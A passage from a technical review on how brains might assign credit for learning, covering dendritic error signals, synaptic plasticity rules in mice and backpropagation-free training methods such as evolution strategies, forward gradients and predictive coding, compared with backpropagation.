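Neuron-specific errors are hard to look for because nobody knows how a given neuron affects an ordinary skill. Mark Harnett's laboratory at MIT solved this with a brain-computer interface, in which the experimenters decide each neuron's role in the task. The numbers below come from the preprint, *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* (Francioni, Tang and colleagues, 2025). *Nature* published the study on February 25, 2026, according to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences.

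The team picked eight or ten neurons in each mouse's retrosplenial cortex, an area toward the back of the brain, and randomly divided them into two equal groups. Activity in the "plus" neurons turned a striped pattern on a screen toward a target angle, and activity in the "minus" neurons turned it away. A mouse that reached the target within 28 seconds got sugar water. The team set the target so that chance activity would reach it about half the time. Six mice trained for 14 days. From day 9 onward, they succeeded in 80% of trials, mainly by quieting the minus neurons.

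Feedback from other areas tends to arrive at the far ends of a cortical neuron's apical dendrites, the branches that reach toward the brain's surface. Signals there usually coincide with signals in the cell body, so the researchers compared their sizes. Suppose a cell-body signal of 2 normally comes with a dendritic signal of 3. A dendritic signal of 3.5 then has an excess of 0.5, which the cell body's activity doesn't explain. These were the average excesses, in standard deviations:

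| | Plus neurons | Minus neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Error shrinking | 0.005 | −0.14 |
| Error growing | −0.10 | 0.05 |

The two groups moved in opposite directions in all six mice, whereas a broadcast signal would have moved them in the same direction. The pattern held among neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both conditions.

The team then used light to switch on inhibitory neurons that act on the apical dendrites. The difference between the groups disappeared, and mice trained this way succeeded in only 56% of trials from day 9 onward, which was not significantly better than chance. This is the best evidence that the signals matter for learning, but in a separate recording the intervention also cut the rate of signals in the cell bodies by almost 80%. The researchers reset the target to allow for the lower activity, but a mouse whose neurons are this inactive might learn poorly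 for many reasons.

The effect is also small, about 0.15 of a standard deviation. An important difference from backpropagation is that the dendritic signals followed whether the error was growing or shrinking, rather than how large it was. Under backpropagation, a network that is far from its target but improving still has a large error. This result and O'Reilly's theory both involve change over time, but the researchers measured changes in error over two-second windows, ten times as long as his cycle, and his theory doesn't need a separate signal in the dendrites.

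Francioni and colleagues say their results could also fit target learning, where feedback carries a target instead of an error. They don't know where the signals come from, or whether the signals change synapses or only affect activity at the time. The chosen neurons also controlled the screen directly, so they acted as output neurons. Similar signals appeared in other neurons whose activity resembled that of the plus or minus group, but nobody knew what effect those neurons had on the task, so the hard part of credit assignment, getting errors to hidden neurons, is still untested.

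### Two rules in one neuron

Most of the models in earlier sections apply one rule to every synapse of a given kind. William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama of the University of California, San Diego, found that a single neuron can use at least two rules. They followed individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice learning a movement. Carboncopies Foundation's *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules across dendritic compartments* (2025) summarizes their paper, which appeared in *Science* that April.

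A synapse on the basal dendrites, which branch out around the cell body, tended to strengthen if it was active when the neuron fired. This is close to Hebb's rule. A synapse on the apical dendrites tended to strengthen if it was active together with its neighbors on the same branch. When the researchers stopped the neurons from firing, the basal synapses strengthened less and the apical ones strengthened as before, which shows that the two patterns were not just a statistical accident.

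An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity*, Godenzini, Shai and Palmer (2022) taught mice to fear a sound. Afterward, the sound produced larger responses in the uppermost apical branches of neurons in the auditory cortex, but not in their basal dendrites.

In UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns*, Komiyama says the finding "fundamentally changes" how we understand the brain's solution to credit assignment. The finding rules out the simplest picture, in which every synapse on a neuron follows the same rule. But Wright's team didn't identify any error signal, so it is hard to say what problem the two rules solve together.

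The result is mixed evidence for the MIT group's two-signal rule. The apical synapses changed during learning, as the self-assembling motif requires if they carry feedback. But these changes seemed to depend on neighboring synapses rather than on the neuron's other set of inputs. The basal synapses are harder to interpret because two-signal learning can also look Hebbian.

Branches of one neuron can also learn at different speeds. Halilovic, in *Neuroscientists have vastly underestimated brain cells' computing power*, reports on a July 2026 study of the hippocampus by Attila Losonczy and colleagues. When mice entered a new virtual environment, some dendrites began to respond to a location before the cell body, which responded only after repeated exploration. This looks a little like prospective configuration, because part of the neuron adopts the new activity early. But the team recorded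 voltage, not synaptic strength, so some synapses on those dendrites may already have changed.

### One experience, several seconds

Many neurons in the hippocampus are place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular spot. A silent cell can become a place cell after a single plateau potential, a large and prolonged electrical response in its dendrites. If experimenters trigger one by injecting current as a mouse runs past a chosen point, the cell fires around that point on later laps. Researchers call this behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity.

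Suppose a mouse runs at 25 centimeters a second and the plateau occurs at the 100-centimeter mark. Inputs active two seconds earlier, at the 50-centimeter mark, can strengthen too, even though the cell was silent at the time. On the next lap, the cell may start to fire before the 100-centimeter mark, which could help the mouse anticipate what is coming.

Hebb's rule can't easily explain this. The review *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens* notes that the change needs neither repetition nor joint activity of the sending and receiving neurons, and that the input can come before or after the plateau. The Transmitter's *Learning in living mice defies classic synaptic plasticity rule* describes a study of mice learning to navigate a virtual environment. Hebb's rule failed to explain how connections in the hippocampus shifted, and models based on plateaus did better.

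Like the error in backpropagation, a plateau determines when a neuron's synapses change. But an error also has a sign and a size, which reflect how the neuron affects the loss, and nobody has shown that plateaus carry this information. A plateau also makes one large change, whereas gradient descent relies on many small ones. *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations* reports that plateaus can weaken synapses as well as strengthen them, depending on how close in time the plateau is to the cell's existing place field. This process could reshape a cell's response without any measure of the animal's performance.

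Reward may still have an influence. The inputs that trigger plateaus come from the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, and Jang and colleagues note that they can carry cues that predict reward. This would explain why so many place cells respond to rewarded locations. In that case, a plateau would be more like a target, indicating where the cell should respond, than an error. Two preprints from 2025 describe similar plasticity in layer 5 of the neocortex, so this kind of plasticity is probably not limited to the hippocampus.

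The long time window might also be useful for error-driven learning. *On Biologically Plausible Learning in Continuous Time* (2025) models a network that runs continuously, without switching between phases. A synapse learns correctly only while its input and the matching error overlap. If an input lasts 50 milliseconds and the error arrives 30 milliseconds late, they overlap for 20 milliseconds, and learning is 40% as strong as it would be without a delay. With a 50-millisecond delay, there is no overlap and learning stops. To learn reliably, a synapse needs a memory of its recent input that lasts 10 to 100 times as long as the stimulus, or up to a few seconds for typical activity in the cortex. Behavioral timescale plasticity shows that some synapses have such a memory, but not that they use it to learn from errors.

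### The cerebellum's climbing fibers

The most firmly established teaching signal is in the cerebellum, outside the cerebral cortex. Each Purkinje cell, the output neuron of the cerebellum's surface, receives weak inputs from many thousands of granule cells and one very strong input from a climbing fiber that wraps around its dendrites.

In a standard experiment, an animal hears a tone and then feels a puff of air on its eye. The puff activates climbing fibers, and synapses that were carrying the tone's signal just beforehand become weaker. Purkinje cells inhibit their targets, so their weaker response to the tone allows a blink. After enough pairings, the animal blinks at the tone, before the puff arrives.

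Neuroscientists long treated the climbing fiber's signal as all or nothing. The review *Climbing Fibers Provide Graded Error Signals in Cerebellar Learning* argues that the signal can vary with the error, which brings it closer to what gradient descent needs. The exact learning rule is still disputed. In one proposal, a synapse weakens only if a spontaneous climbing fiber signal accompanies its input and another signal indicates an error afterward. This would be a perturbation method, in which the cell makes a random change and learns from the result. The review says existing data on eye movements don't support this proposal. Climbing fibers affect more than one kind of synapse. In awake mice, activating them together with granule cells strengthened inhibitory synapses, according to *All-optical voltage interrogation for probing synaptic plasticity in vivo*.

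Climbing fibers show that a brain can deliver error signals to individual cells. But each cell needs its own fiber, and nobody has found comparable wiring in the cortex.

### How often a teaching signal has to arrive

Even a perfectly accurate teaching signal may be useless if it comes too rarely. Vastola (2026), in *On the Stability of Learning*, starts with one weight, w, whose best value is w*. The loss is

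L = ½ × s × (w − w*)²

where s is the curvature, which sets how quickly the gradient grows as the weight moves away from its best value. The gradient is s times the weight's error, w − w*.

Now suppose the gradient reaches the synapse only at random moments. Let ρ be the average number of arrivals in one unit of learning time, which is 1 divided by the learning rate. To learn as fast on average as it would with a continuous signal, the synapse has to change by 1/ρ times the gradient at each arrival. Therefore

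error after an arrival = (1 − s/ρ) × error before

The error shrinks only if the number in parentheses is between −1 and 1, which requires ρ to be greater than s/2. With s = 1, the threshold is half an arrival per unit of learning time. The table shows three cases that start with an error of 1.

| Arrival rate ρ | Each arrival multiplies the error by | Error after three arrivals | Average error after one unit of time | Average squared error after one unit of time |
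|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | −0.25 | −0.016 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| 0.4 | −1.5 | −3.375 | 0.37 | 1.65 |

The average error is the same in every row, so a researcher who looked only at averages would conclude that all three synapses learn equally well. In the last row, about 67% of synapses receive no signal in the first unit of time and keep an error of 1, while about 27% receive one signal and overshoot to an error of −1.5. Positive and negative errors partly cancel in the average, but the typical size of the error keeps growing.

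For a single weight, this is overshoot from too large a step, as in the two-weight chain at a learning rate of 1. Vastola shows that the problem persists when many synapses receive signals at different times. In a small two-layer network, the loss blew up when the arrival rate was 2% below the threshold, still looked unstable at 1.3 times the threshold, and fell smoothly at twice the threshold. Extra depth made little difference in the simplest deep network.

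Pulling weights toward zero, as weight decay does, makes learning more stable but less accurate. When the pull is as strong as the curvature, the threshold halves, but the weight settles at half its best value. Neighboring neurons could also share information about their weights, which would lower the threshold but blur the differences between them.

The condition limits how fast a synapse can learn, because ρ depends on the learning rate as well as the clock. If s is 1 and a signal comes every ten seconds, the unit of learning time must be longer than five seconds. O'Reilly's cycle, with about five signals a second, would easily satisfy the condition if every cycle delivered a usable error. Plateau potentials fit gradient descent less well because they are occasional and cause large changes. Nobody has measured the arrival rate or the curvature for a real synapse, so the condition doesn't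 yet rule out any theory.

### Which claims survive

Hebb's rule describes some synapses well, including the basal ones in Wright's experiment, but it doesn't explain why the order of activity mattered in Jang's slices, or how a hippocampal cell learns from inputs that came seconds before it fired. Harnett's laboratory found opposite signals in neurons with opposite effects, which is evidence against the idea that the cortex learns only from broadcast rewards.

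Synapses don't all seem to follow the same rule, but they could still play different parts in a single algorithm, much as the forward and feedback connections do in many of the models.

The cortex may approximate backpropagation, but this is unproven. Harnett's results make it more plausible than it was a few years ago, but the cerebellum also has neuron-specific errors, without a backward pass. Prospective configuration has less direct support from neurons, because its evidence comes mainly from behavior, brain scans and simulations.

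### An experiment to separate the views

An experiment modeled on the example of the bear at the river might distinguish the main theories. Researchers would teach a mouse that a visual pattern predicts both a tone and an odor. They would then look for a neuron that responds to the pattern and excites both the neurons that respond to the tone and those that respond to the odor. To find one, they could stimulate candidates one at a time and record which other neurons respond. Then they would show the mouse the pattern and deliver the odor without the tone.

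The synapse from the shared neuron to an odor neuron is the one to watch, because the mouse predicted the odor correctly. Suppose the missing tone lowers the shared neuron's activity from 1 to ⅔, as in the bear simulation, while the odor keeps the odor neuron at 1. The rule that Jang's group tested gives ⅔ × 1 − 1 × 1 = −⅓, so the synapse should weaken. In predictive coding, the lower activity leaves the predicted odor ⅓ too low, so the synapse should strengthen to compensate.

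| Theory | Shared neuron when the tone is missing | Its synapse onto the odor neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation with errors in dendrites | Dendritic signal changes, firing hardly does | No change |
| Temporal derivative, as Jang's group tested it | Firing falls | Weakens |
| Prospective configuration, using predictive coding | Firing falls | Strengthens |

Like backpropagation, a simpler form of O'Reilly's rule that uses only the change in the receiving neuron predicts no change in this synapse. Researchers could still distinguish the two by the shared neuron's firing. They could also repeat the test with a drug that blocks synaptic change. If the firing still fell, learning could not have caused the shift in activity. Researchers could use ordinary trials with both the tone and the odor to measure how much Hebbian strengthening to subtract.

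Most of the necessary techniques exist. Wright's team tracked single synapses during learning, and the mice in *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning* took about seven minutes to learn to control a device with one neuron, fast enough to observe in a single session. The main obstacle is that only the first trial with the tone missing gives a clear result. After that, a mouse that learns by backpropagation would also expect the odor less, find that it still came, and strengthen the same synapse. One trial changes a synapse very little, so researchers would need to average over many synapses, and probably over many sets of patterns, tones and odors.

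## Whether any other rule can train large networks as cheaply

A company that trains language models needs a learning rule it can afford to run on trillions of tokens, a requirement that doesn't apply to a brain's learning rule. Backpropagation sets a demanding standard because it finds the gradient for every weight with about as much computation as three forward passes. Other rules are designed to save memory, skip the backward pass or run on simpler chips. Their disadvantages depend mostly on whether training starts from random weights or from a model already trained with backpropagation.

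### Why random trial and error is costly

Perturbation methods change the weights at random and measure the effect on the loss. An efficient version uses bad changes as well as good ones. It picks a random direction, measures the slope of the loss along it, and multiplies the direction by the slope to estimate the gradient.

In the two-weight chain, the true gradient was −2 for w1 and −0.5 for w2. If the random direction raises both weights equally, the slope is −2 − 0.5 = −2.5, so the estimate is −2.5 for each weight. If the direction raises w1 and lowers w2 by the same amount, the slope is −2 + 0.5 = −1.5, so the estimate is −1.5 for w1 and +1.5 for w2, and the w2 estimate has the wrong sign. The two estimates average to −2 for w1 and −0.5 for w2, which is the true gradient.

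This works for any number of weights. Let g be the gradient and v a random direction whose N entries are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The slope along v is g · v, and

estimate = (g · v) × v

The estimate is correct on average because each entry is the right value times the square of a random number, which averages 1, plus products of independent random numbers, which average zero.

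The trouble is its length. Rotate the axes so that the gradient lies along the first one. This changes nothing, because bell-curve noise looks the same from every angle. With |g| for the gradient's length, the slope is |g| × v1, and

squared length = |g|² × v1² × (v1² + v2² + … + vN²)

The average of v1⁴ is 3, and v1² times each of the other N − 1 squares averages 1. The total is 3 + (N − 1) = N + 2, so the estimate's expected squared length is (N + 2) times the gradient's. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) derive the same factor differently in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*.

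For a model with a billion weights, the estimate is typically about 32,000 times as long as the true gradient, and nearly all of that length is noise. The learning rate has to shrink to match. If the loss has the same curvature s in every direction, a step at learning rate η changes it on average by

−η × |g|² + ½ × s × η² × (N + 2) × |g|²

The first term is progress and the second is damage from overshooting. At the best learning rate, 1/(s × (N + 2)), the loss falls by only 1/(N + 2) as much as in the best step with the exact gradient. With a billion weights, matching one exact step takes about a billion random steps, which is no better than nudging the weights one at a time.

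Averaging several directions before each step helps only in proportion to their number. With n directions, the factor N + 2 becomes 1 + (N + 1)/n, so for a billion-weight model the factor is still about 1,000 with a million directions. *The Cost of Avoiding Backpropagation* (Panchal, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) proves a matching limit on the learning rate. Measuring the slope more precisely wouldn't help, because the noise comes from the choice of direction.

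### Why fine-tuning escapes the worst of it

In a trained model, most directions seem to have little effect on any one new task, although the calculation assumed that they all matter equally. Suppose the loss curves along only r directions and is flat along the rest. Noise in the flat directions doesn't change the loss, so the factor in the second term drops from N + 2 to r + 2. If r is 1,000, the penalty is about 1,000 even in a model with a billion weights. Gan and Isola's finding that helpful changes are common around large trained models is consistent with this.

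Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, tested the idea with evolution strategies, the main large-scale perturbation method. At each step, an evolution strategy makes a population of randomly altered copies of the model, scores them, and moves the weights toward the copies that scored well. Along flat directions this is a random walk, and Hoy and colleagues derived how far it should go:

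squared distance ≈ α² × T × N / P

Here α is the learning rate, T the number of steps and P the population. They trained a model with about four billion weights on arithmetic puzzles, using a learning rate of 0.00075, 100 steps and a population of 30. The formula predicts a distance of 86.6, and the weights moved 87.3. After three more tasks, the predicted distance was 173.2 and the measured one 173.0. GRPO, which uses backpropagation, moved the weights by 1.0 on the first task and 1.8 in total.

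Despite this, the two methods reached similar accuracy. On the arithmetic puzzles, 100 steps of the evolution strategy raised the score from 20.5% to 75.1%, and GRPO raised it to 74.5%. Models made by blending the two final models' weights in various proportions worked about as well. So most of the evolution strategy's change to the weights was irrelevant to the task, and a small part of it produced the improvement.

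### Evolution strategies at scale

In 2017 a team at OpenAI that included Sutskever used evolution strategies to train game-playing networks, with populations of up to 1,440 copies. Besides the mathematical problem, larger networks were hard to train this way because each copy needs its own random change to every weight, and moving those numbers around takes up most of the chips' time.

In November 2025 a team led from the University of Oxford found a way around this. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, call their method EGGROLL. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a full set of random changes has about 16.8 million numbers. EGGROLL draws one random list for the outputs, a, and one for the inputs, b, and changes each weight in proportion to the product of its two entries. This takes only 8,192 numbers. With W for the layer's weights,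 x for its input and σ for the size of the change, the altered layer computes

W × x + σ × a × (b · x)

Every copy uses the same W, so a chip can process thousands of copies in one large multiplication and separately add the second term, which takes little computation. Training ran about a hundred times as fast for models with a billion weights, reaching up to 91% of the speed of simply running the model. Each copy's change is very restricted, but the combined update isn't, because it adds up changes from many copies.

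The team used the method to train a small language model from scratch. The network had six layers, each 256 numbers wide, and predicted text one character at a time using only 8-bit integers. Its only activation function was the clipping that occurs when an integer gets too large. With a population of 1,048,576, the loss on new text was 3.40 bits per byte. A transformer of the same depth and width, trained by backpropagation on the same amount of data per step, reached 3.58.

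This result shows that random changes can train a language model from scratch, including one with no usable slopes, if the model is small and the population is enormous. A population of two did far worse than the larger ones, as the noise calculation would suggest. The result does not show that evolution strategies are better at pretraining. The larger population used around 180 times as many GPU-hours, and the transformer learned by plain stochastic gradient descent, which usually trains transformers much less well than Adam. The networks also had different designs, so the comparison was not only between learning rules.

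The fine-tuning results are more impressive. On arithmetic puzzles, a model with 1.5 billion weights reached 35% with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO in the same time on the same chip. With 14 billion weights, a model improved from 13% to 30% on one set of competition math problems and from 7% to 33% on another, but only from 11% to 13% on a third. GRPO would not fit in memory at that size because Adam stores extra numbers for every weight. These models used RWKV-7, a recurrent design that needs little memory per answer, which makes large populations easier to run. On Qwen models, ordinary transformers, EGGROLL and GRPO performed about equally.

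Kaya and Hashemi's September 2026 analysis explains why the shortcut adds so little noise. Using two lists in place of a full set of changes increases the noise by 0.098% in a layer 4,096 numbers wide. They also found that, for one specially constructed loss, the method moves away from the best setting. This happens only when the random changes are large enough for the loss to bend in complicated ways, and using two pairs of lists prevents it.

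In small blocks of a real language model, the average estimate stayed within about 12 degrees of the gradient from backpropagation. But this accuracy required 8,192 directions for blocks of 256 weights, or 32 per weight. At the same ratio, estimating the full gradient of a billion-weight model would take 32 billion directions.

EGGROLL tests each direction twice, once forward and once in reverse. Kaya and Hashemi tested each direction once and compared its score with the average score of the other copies. With the time saved, a 14-billion-weight model improved from 71.2% to 79.1% on school math. This easy gain suggests that evolution strategies still have room to improve on ordinary chips.

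### Where exact gradients still win

Panchal and colleagues reached a much less favorable conclusion about perturbation methods. They fine-tuned language and vision-language models of up to eight billion weights on tasks such as classifying news articles and answering questions about images. When backpropagation saved memory by recomputing activity instead of storing it, it used about as much memory as the perturbation methods, whose supporters often point to their low memory use. It also took less than a third of the computation and was between 4.5% and 31.1% more accurate. *Memory Savings at What Cost?*, the version published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, adds that the alternatives become less stable as models grow.

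The two sets of results probably differ because the tasks provided different kinds of feedback. In Panchal's tasks, every example came with a right answer, so backpropagation could compute an exact gradient for it. In reinforcement learning, a model writes a whole answer and gets a score at the end. GRPO has to estimate from a few sampled answers which choices helped, so its gradient is noisy, like an evolution strategy's, and the evolution strategy is at less of a disadvantage.

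### Forgetting

Weight changes that are irrelevant to a new task may still affect performance on an old one. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues reported this problem in January 2026 in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on arithmetic puzzles while tracking its score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. With an evolution strategy, progress on the puzzles had almost stopped after about 200 steps, but the HellaSwag score kept falling and ended about 10% below its best. With GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed steady. The evolution strategy moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO did and changed nearly all of them, while GRPO left about 95% almost unchanged.

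Hoy and colleagues found milder forgetting in their larger model. After training with the evolution strategy on four tasks in turn, the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while with GRPO it rose slightly to 78.3%. On an instruction-following test, the score rose 2.2 points with the evolution strategy and fell 1.3 points with GRPO. Stopping after 100 steps per task instead of 300 largely prevented forgetting of earlier tasks but sacrificed some accuracy on each new one.

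Both studies used a population of 30. By Hoy's formula, a population of 8,192 would cut the wandering by a factor of about 16 for the same number of steps and learning rate. EGGROLL makes populations of that size practical, so forgetting may be a problem of small populations, though neither study tested this.

### Splitting the forward gradient

Forward gradients also use random directions, but they compute the slope exactly. For each neuron, the forward pass computes the activity and the rate at which it would change along the chosen direction. The same pass gives the slope of the loss, so no backward pass is needed. The squared length of the gradient estimate is still, on average, N + 2 times that of the true gradient.

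*Backpropagation-Free Trunk Training via the Split Forward Gradients* (Qin and Huang, July 2026) reduced the noise by estimating less of the gradient. The last layer, or head, doesn't need an estimate because its gradient, like that of w2 in the two-weight chain, is the output error times the incoming activity. Only the earlier layers, or trunk, use random directions. The program calculates how a random change in the trunk would alter the activity reaching the head, then uses the head's exact calculation to find how much that would change the loss.

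The method suits small language models because the head, which scores every possible next token, can hold most of the weights. It held 80% of them in the 16-million-weight transformer that Qin and Huang trained on Wikipedia articles. They measured the network's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens it was choosing among at each step, so lower is better.

| Method | Perplexity |
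|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 150 |
| Counting which tokens follow which | 198 |
| Split forward gradient, small steps in the trunk | 387 |
| Random trunk left unchanged | 668 |
| Split forward gradient, full steps in the trunk | 1,733 |
| Ordinary forward gradient | 2,885 |

Training the trunk at full step size gave worse results than leaving it random. Qin and Huang attribute this to Adam, which gives every weight a step of similar size whether its gradient is reliable or mostly noise. Cutting the trunk's steps to 3% of their normal size fixed this, but the network still did worse than a simple table of token pairs. Each training step took 3.2 times as long as with backpropagation but used 35% less memory. The split is a clear improvement on ordinary forward gradients, but it will help less in larger transformers, where the trunk holds nearly all the weights.

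### Training layers separately

Hinton's Forward-Forward algorithm gives each layer its own goal. The network makes one forward pass on real data and another on false data. Each layer tries to have high "goodness" on the real data and low goodness on the false data, where goodness is usually the sum of its squared activities. If a layer's two neurons have activities of 1 and 2, its goodness is 5. With a threshold of 2, the layer treats the data as real with a probability of

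1 / (1 + e^−(5 − 2)) ≈ 0.95

For labeled images, a program can write the label into the image, using the right label for real data and a wrong one for false data. A layer can learn immediately because it doesn't have to wait for an error from later layers. But it gets no information about how its output affects those layers, and the method has done much worse on harder images. In Qin and Huang's tests, it classified 48.8% of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 88.2% for backpropagation in a different, better-suited network.

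In *Adaptive Multi-Scale Goodness Aggregation for Forward–Forward Learning*, Beigzad and Verma (2026) tried to improve the goals. Their variant measures goodness over groups of neurons as well as whole layers, and it makes the false examples harder and raises the threshold as training goes on. Accuracy rose from 92% to 94.45% on handwritten digits and from 81% to 84.5% on clothing, although the abstract gives smaller gains. The improved networks also had an extra layer. Hinton had already reported an error of about 1.4% on the digits in 2022 with a larger network, so the 92% baseline was weak.

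NoProp, which Qinyu Li, Yee Whye Teh and Razvan Pascanu proposed in 2025, divides a network into blocks and trains them with a method borrowed from image generators that turn random noise into pictures. Each block receives the input and a noisy version of the right answer, and learns to recover the clean answer. Once trained, the first block starts from pure noise and each later block refines the previous block's guess. No error passes between blocks, so they could all train at the same time on different machines. NoProp still uses backpropagation within each block, so it only shortens the backward pass.

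### Direct feedback in larger networks

Nøkland's direct feedback alignment, which sends the output error straight to every hidden layer, works reasonably well in small networks. *Diffusing Blame* (Yamada, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) reports that it reached 97.6% accuracy on handwritten digits and 69.1% on CIFAR-10. On Craftax, a game of exploration and survival, it scored 19.8, compared with 27.0 for backpropagation.

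The main weakness of direct feedback alignment is in convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. Because these weights are shared, they have little freedom to align with the random feedback. *Scaling Direct Feedback Learning with Jacobian Alignment Guarantees*, published in 2026, reports that the method fails on deep convolutional networks and does poorly on transformers. Julien Launay and colleagues trained transformers with it in 2020, but less accurately than with backpropagation. The 2026 paper proposes using forward gradients to bring the feedback connections closer to the correct ones. In very deep networks, the modified method still runs backpropagation occasionally.

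### Predictive coding beyond 100 layers

For a long time, deep predictive coding networks were difficult to train, because errors at the output have to spread back through every layer while the network settles. In 2025 Francesco Innocenti, El Mehdi Achour and Christopher Buckley trained predictive coding networks with up to 128 layers. Their networks had shortcuts that carry activity past each layer, and they scaled down each layer's contribution more in deeper and wider networks. This kept the activity stable, and settings tuned on a small network also worked on a large one.

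These simple classification tasks need far fewer than 128 layers, so the result shows that predictive coding can now train networks this deep, but not that it can make good use of the depth. The best evidence on harder tasks is still the ten-layer network from Kerjan and colleagues, which came within about one percentage point of backpropagation on full-size photographs. Results depend heavily on the version of predictive coding. In Qin and Huang's tests, a more basic version reached 40.7% on CIFAR-10 and did no better than guessing on a similar dataset with 100 categories.

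### Measured time and memory

Claims that these methods save computation often rest on theory. Kapš, Bertalanič and Fortuna measured the savings in *Backpropagation-free Deep Learning for Time-Series Classification* (2026), using 112 datasets of measurements taken over time, such as heart recordings and sensor readings. For each method, they found a good network, then trained the same network with backpropagation. They included direct random target projection, a variant of direct feedback that sends each layer the right answer instead of the error, so layers can learn during the forward pass.

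| Method | Seconds per dataset | With backpropagation | Peak memory (MB) | With backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct feedback alignment | 15.0 | 13.7 | 531 | 521 |
| Direct random target projection | 21.2 | 19.3 | 532 | 574 |
| NoProp | 500 | 338 | 133 | 215 |

Sending the answer instead of the error removes one of the backward pass's two large multiplications, which cut total arithmetic by a third. Training was still slower on average because software libraries have highly optimized backward passes. It was faster only on recordings longer than about 700 time steps. NoProp used 38% less memory and 20% less energy but took 48% longer. The program trained its blocks one after another, so training them in parallel on several machines might reduce the time.

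Direct feedback alignment saved nothing. The network selected by the search kept its convolutional layers random and trained only the last few layers. Kapš and colleagues also compared the three methods with ROCKET, which uses fixed random filters by design and trains only a simple classifier on top. ROCKET took less than four seconds per dataset and was more accurate than all of them, so random features explain much of what direct feedback alignment achieved here.

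The next table gives the largest or most demanding test described above for each method. The networks and tasks differ, so the rows aren't a ranking.

| Method | Signal used for learning | Test | Result, with backpropagation second | Cost relative to backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategies, from scratch | One score per altered copy | Small character-level language model | 3.40 and 3.58 bits per byte, different networks | About 180 times the GPU-hours |
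| Evolution strategies, fine-tuning | One score per altered copy | Language model with 14 billion weights | No comparison at this size; similar to GRPO in smaller transformers | Less memory, more forgetting with small populations |
| Split forward gradient | Slope along random directions, exact gradient for the last layer | Language model with 16 million weights | Perplexity of 387 and 150 | 3.2 times as long per step, 35% less memory |
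| Forward-Forward | Each layer's activity on real and false data | CIFAR-10 photographs | 48.8% and 88.2%, different networks | Two forward passes, no stored activity |
| NoProp | Noisy copy of the right answer | 112 time-series datasets | F1 score of 0.79, and 0.84 for a leading network | 48% more time, 38% less memory |
| Direct feedback alignment | Output error through random connections | Craftax | 19.8 and 27.0 | No saving in the time-series tests |
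| Predictive coding, nudged | Change in activity as the network settles | Full-size photographs in 1,000 categories | Top-five error of 13.23% and 12.20% | Repeated settling |

(The F1 score combines two measures: how many of a classifier's detections are right, and how many real cases it finds.)

### Whether the contest is fair

One common reply is that backpropagation has an advantage because today's chips happen to suit it. Al Mubasher and Awad call this an example of the "hardware lottery". Today's network designs suit it too, since engineers adopted shortcuts around layers and methods for keeping activity within range partly because they made backpropagation work better in deep networks. A rival method that has to train the same networks on the same chips is therefore at a disadvantage.

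EGGROLL is good evidence for this argument. It made evolution strategies about a hundred times as fast by rearranging the arithmetic to suit existing chips. Its integer language model is also an example of how a network can be designed when it doesn't have to be differentiable. Other methods have had far less engineering effort, and some of their slowness can surely be fixed.

A better chip would not remove the noise that comes from measuring in random directions, because the number of measurements needed does not depend on how the chip makes them. If hardware made forward passes a million times faster, training a billion-weight model would still be about 1,000 times slower in the worst case. Faster chips also would not give a Forward-Forward layer information about what later layers need.

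Analog hardware would change the comparison more. Some optical chips perform a forward pass with light, using very little energy. To run backpropagation on one, engineers must either send light backward through the chip and measure it inside, or keep an accurate digital model of that chip. Qin and Huang argue that forward gradients are most useful on such hardware, since they need only small changes to the input or weights and a measurement at the output. These measurements also reflect each chip's flaws.

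Equilibrium propagation and predictive coding could also benefit, since a suitable electrical circuit settles by itself. A resistor conducts equally well in both directions, so a network of resistors automatically has the matched connections that equilibrium propagation requires. If large circuits of this kind worked reliably, the computation needed for settling, which is the main burden of these methods, would almost disappear.

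Neuromorphic chips, which communicate in spikes as neurons do, are a less certain case. They save energy because parts that receive no spikes stay almost idle. But Al Mubasher and Awad point out that the chips do not solve credit assignment by themselves, and that the spiking networks that scale best still learn from approximate gradients. Local rules such as the self-assembling motif might suit these chips well, but they would first have to work in much larger networks.

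### Pretraining and fine-tuning at the end of 2026

For pretraining, nothing has come close to replacing backpropagation. If the 180-fold cost of EGGROLL's small language model held at larger sizes, a $10 million training run would cost $1.8 billion, and the noise calculation suggests that the ratio would grow. Sarkar and colleagues see a possible use where text is scarce and computing power is plentiful, because a bigger population improves the model without more data. But backpropagation can also use extra computation to improve a model, by training a larger network or going over the same text several times, and their comparison didn't include either.

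Evolution strategies are now practical for fine-tuning when the only feedback is a score. They can train a model when there is too little memory for backpropagation, and they can improve a system that includes a calculator or another program with no usable gradient. When each example has a right answer, backpropagation is still more accurate and uses less computation. Users who need a model to keep its earlier abilities should also test whether it has lost any.

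The most useful next experiment would be to train a network with a billion weights from scratch without backpropagation, and compare it with a well-tuned network trained by backpropagation with the same total computation. For methods designed for analog chips, total energy would be the fair measure.

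## What a single theory of learning would have to explain

A theory of learning has to explain why such different learning rules work, and whether they are all cases of one principle. An engineer can choose a rule by the resources it needs without settling either point. Researchers have proposed several unifying principles, and some of them seem incompatible although they address different questions.

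### Three levels of explanation

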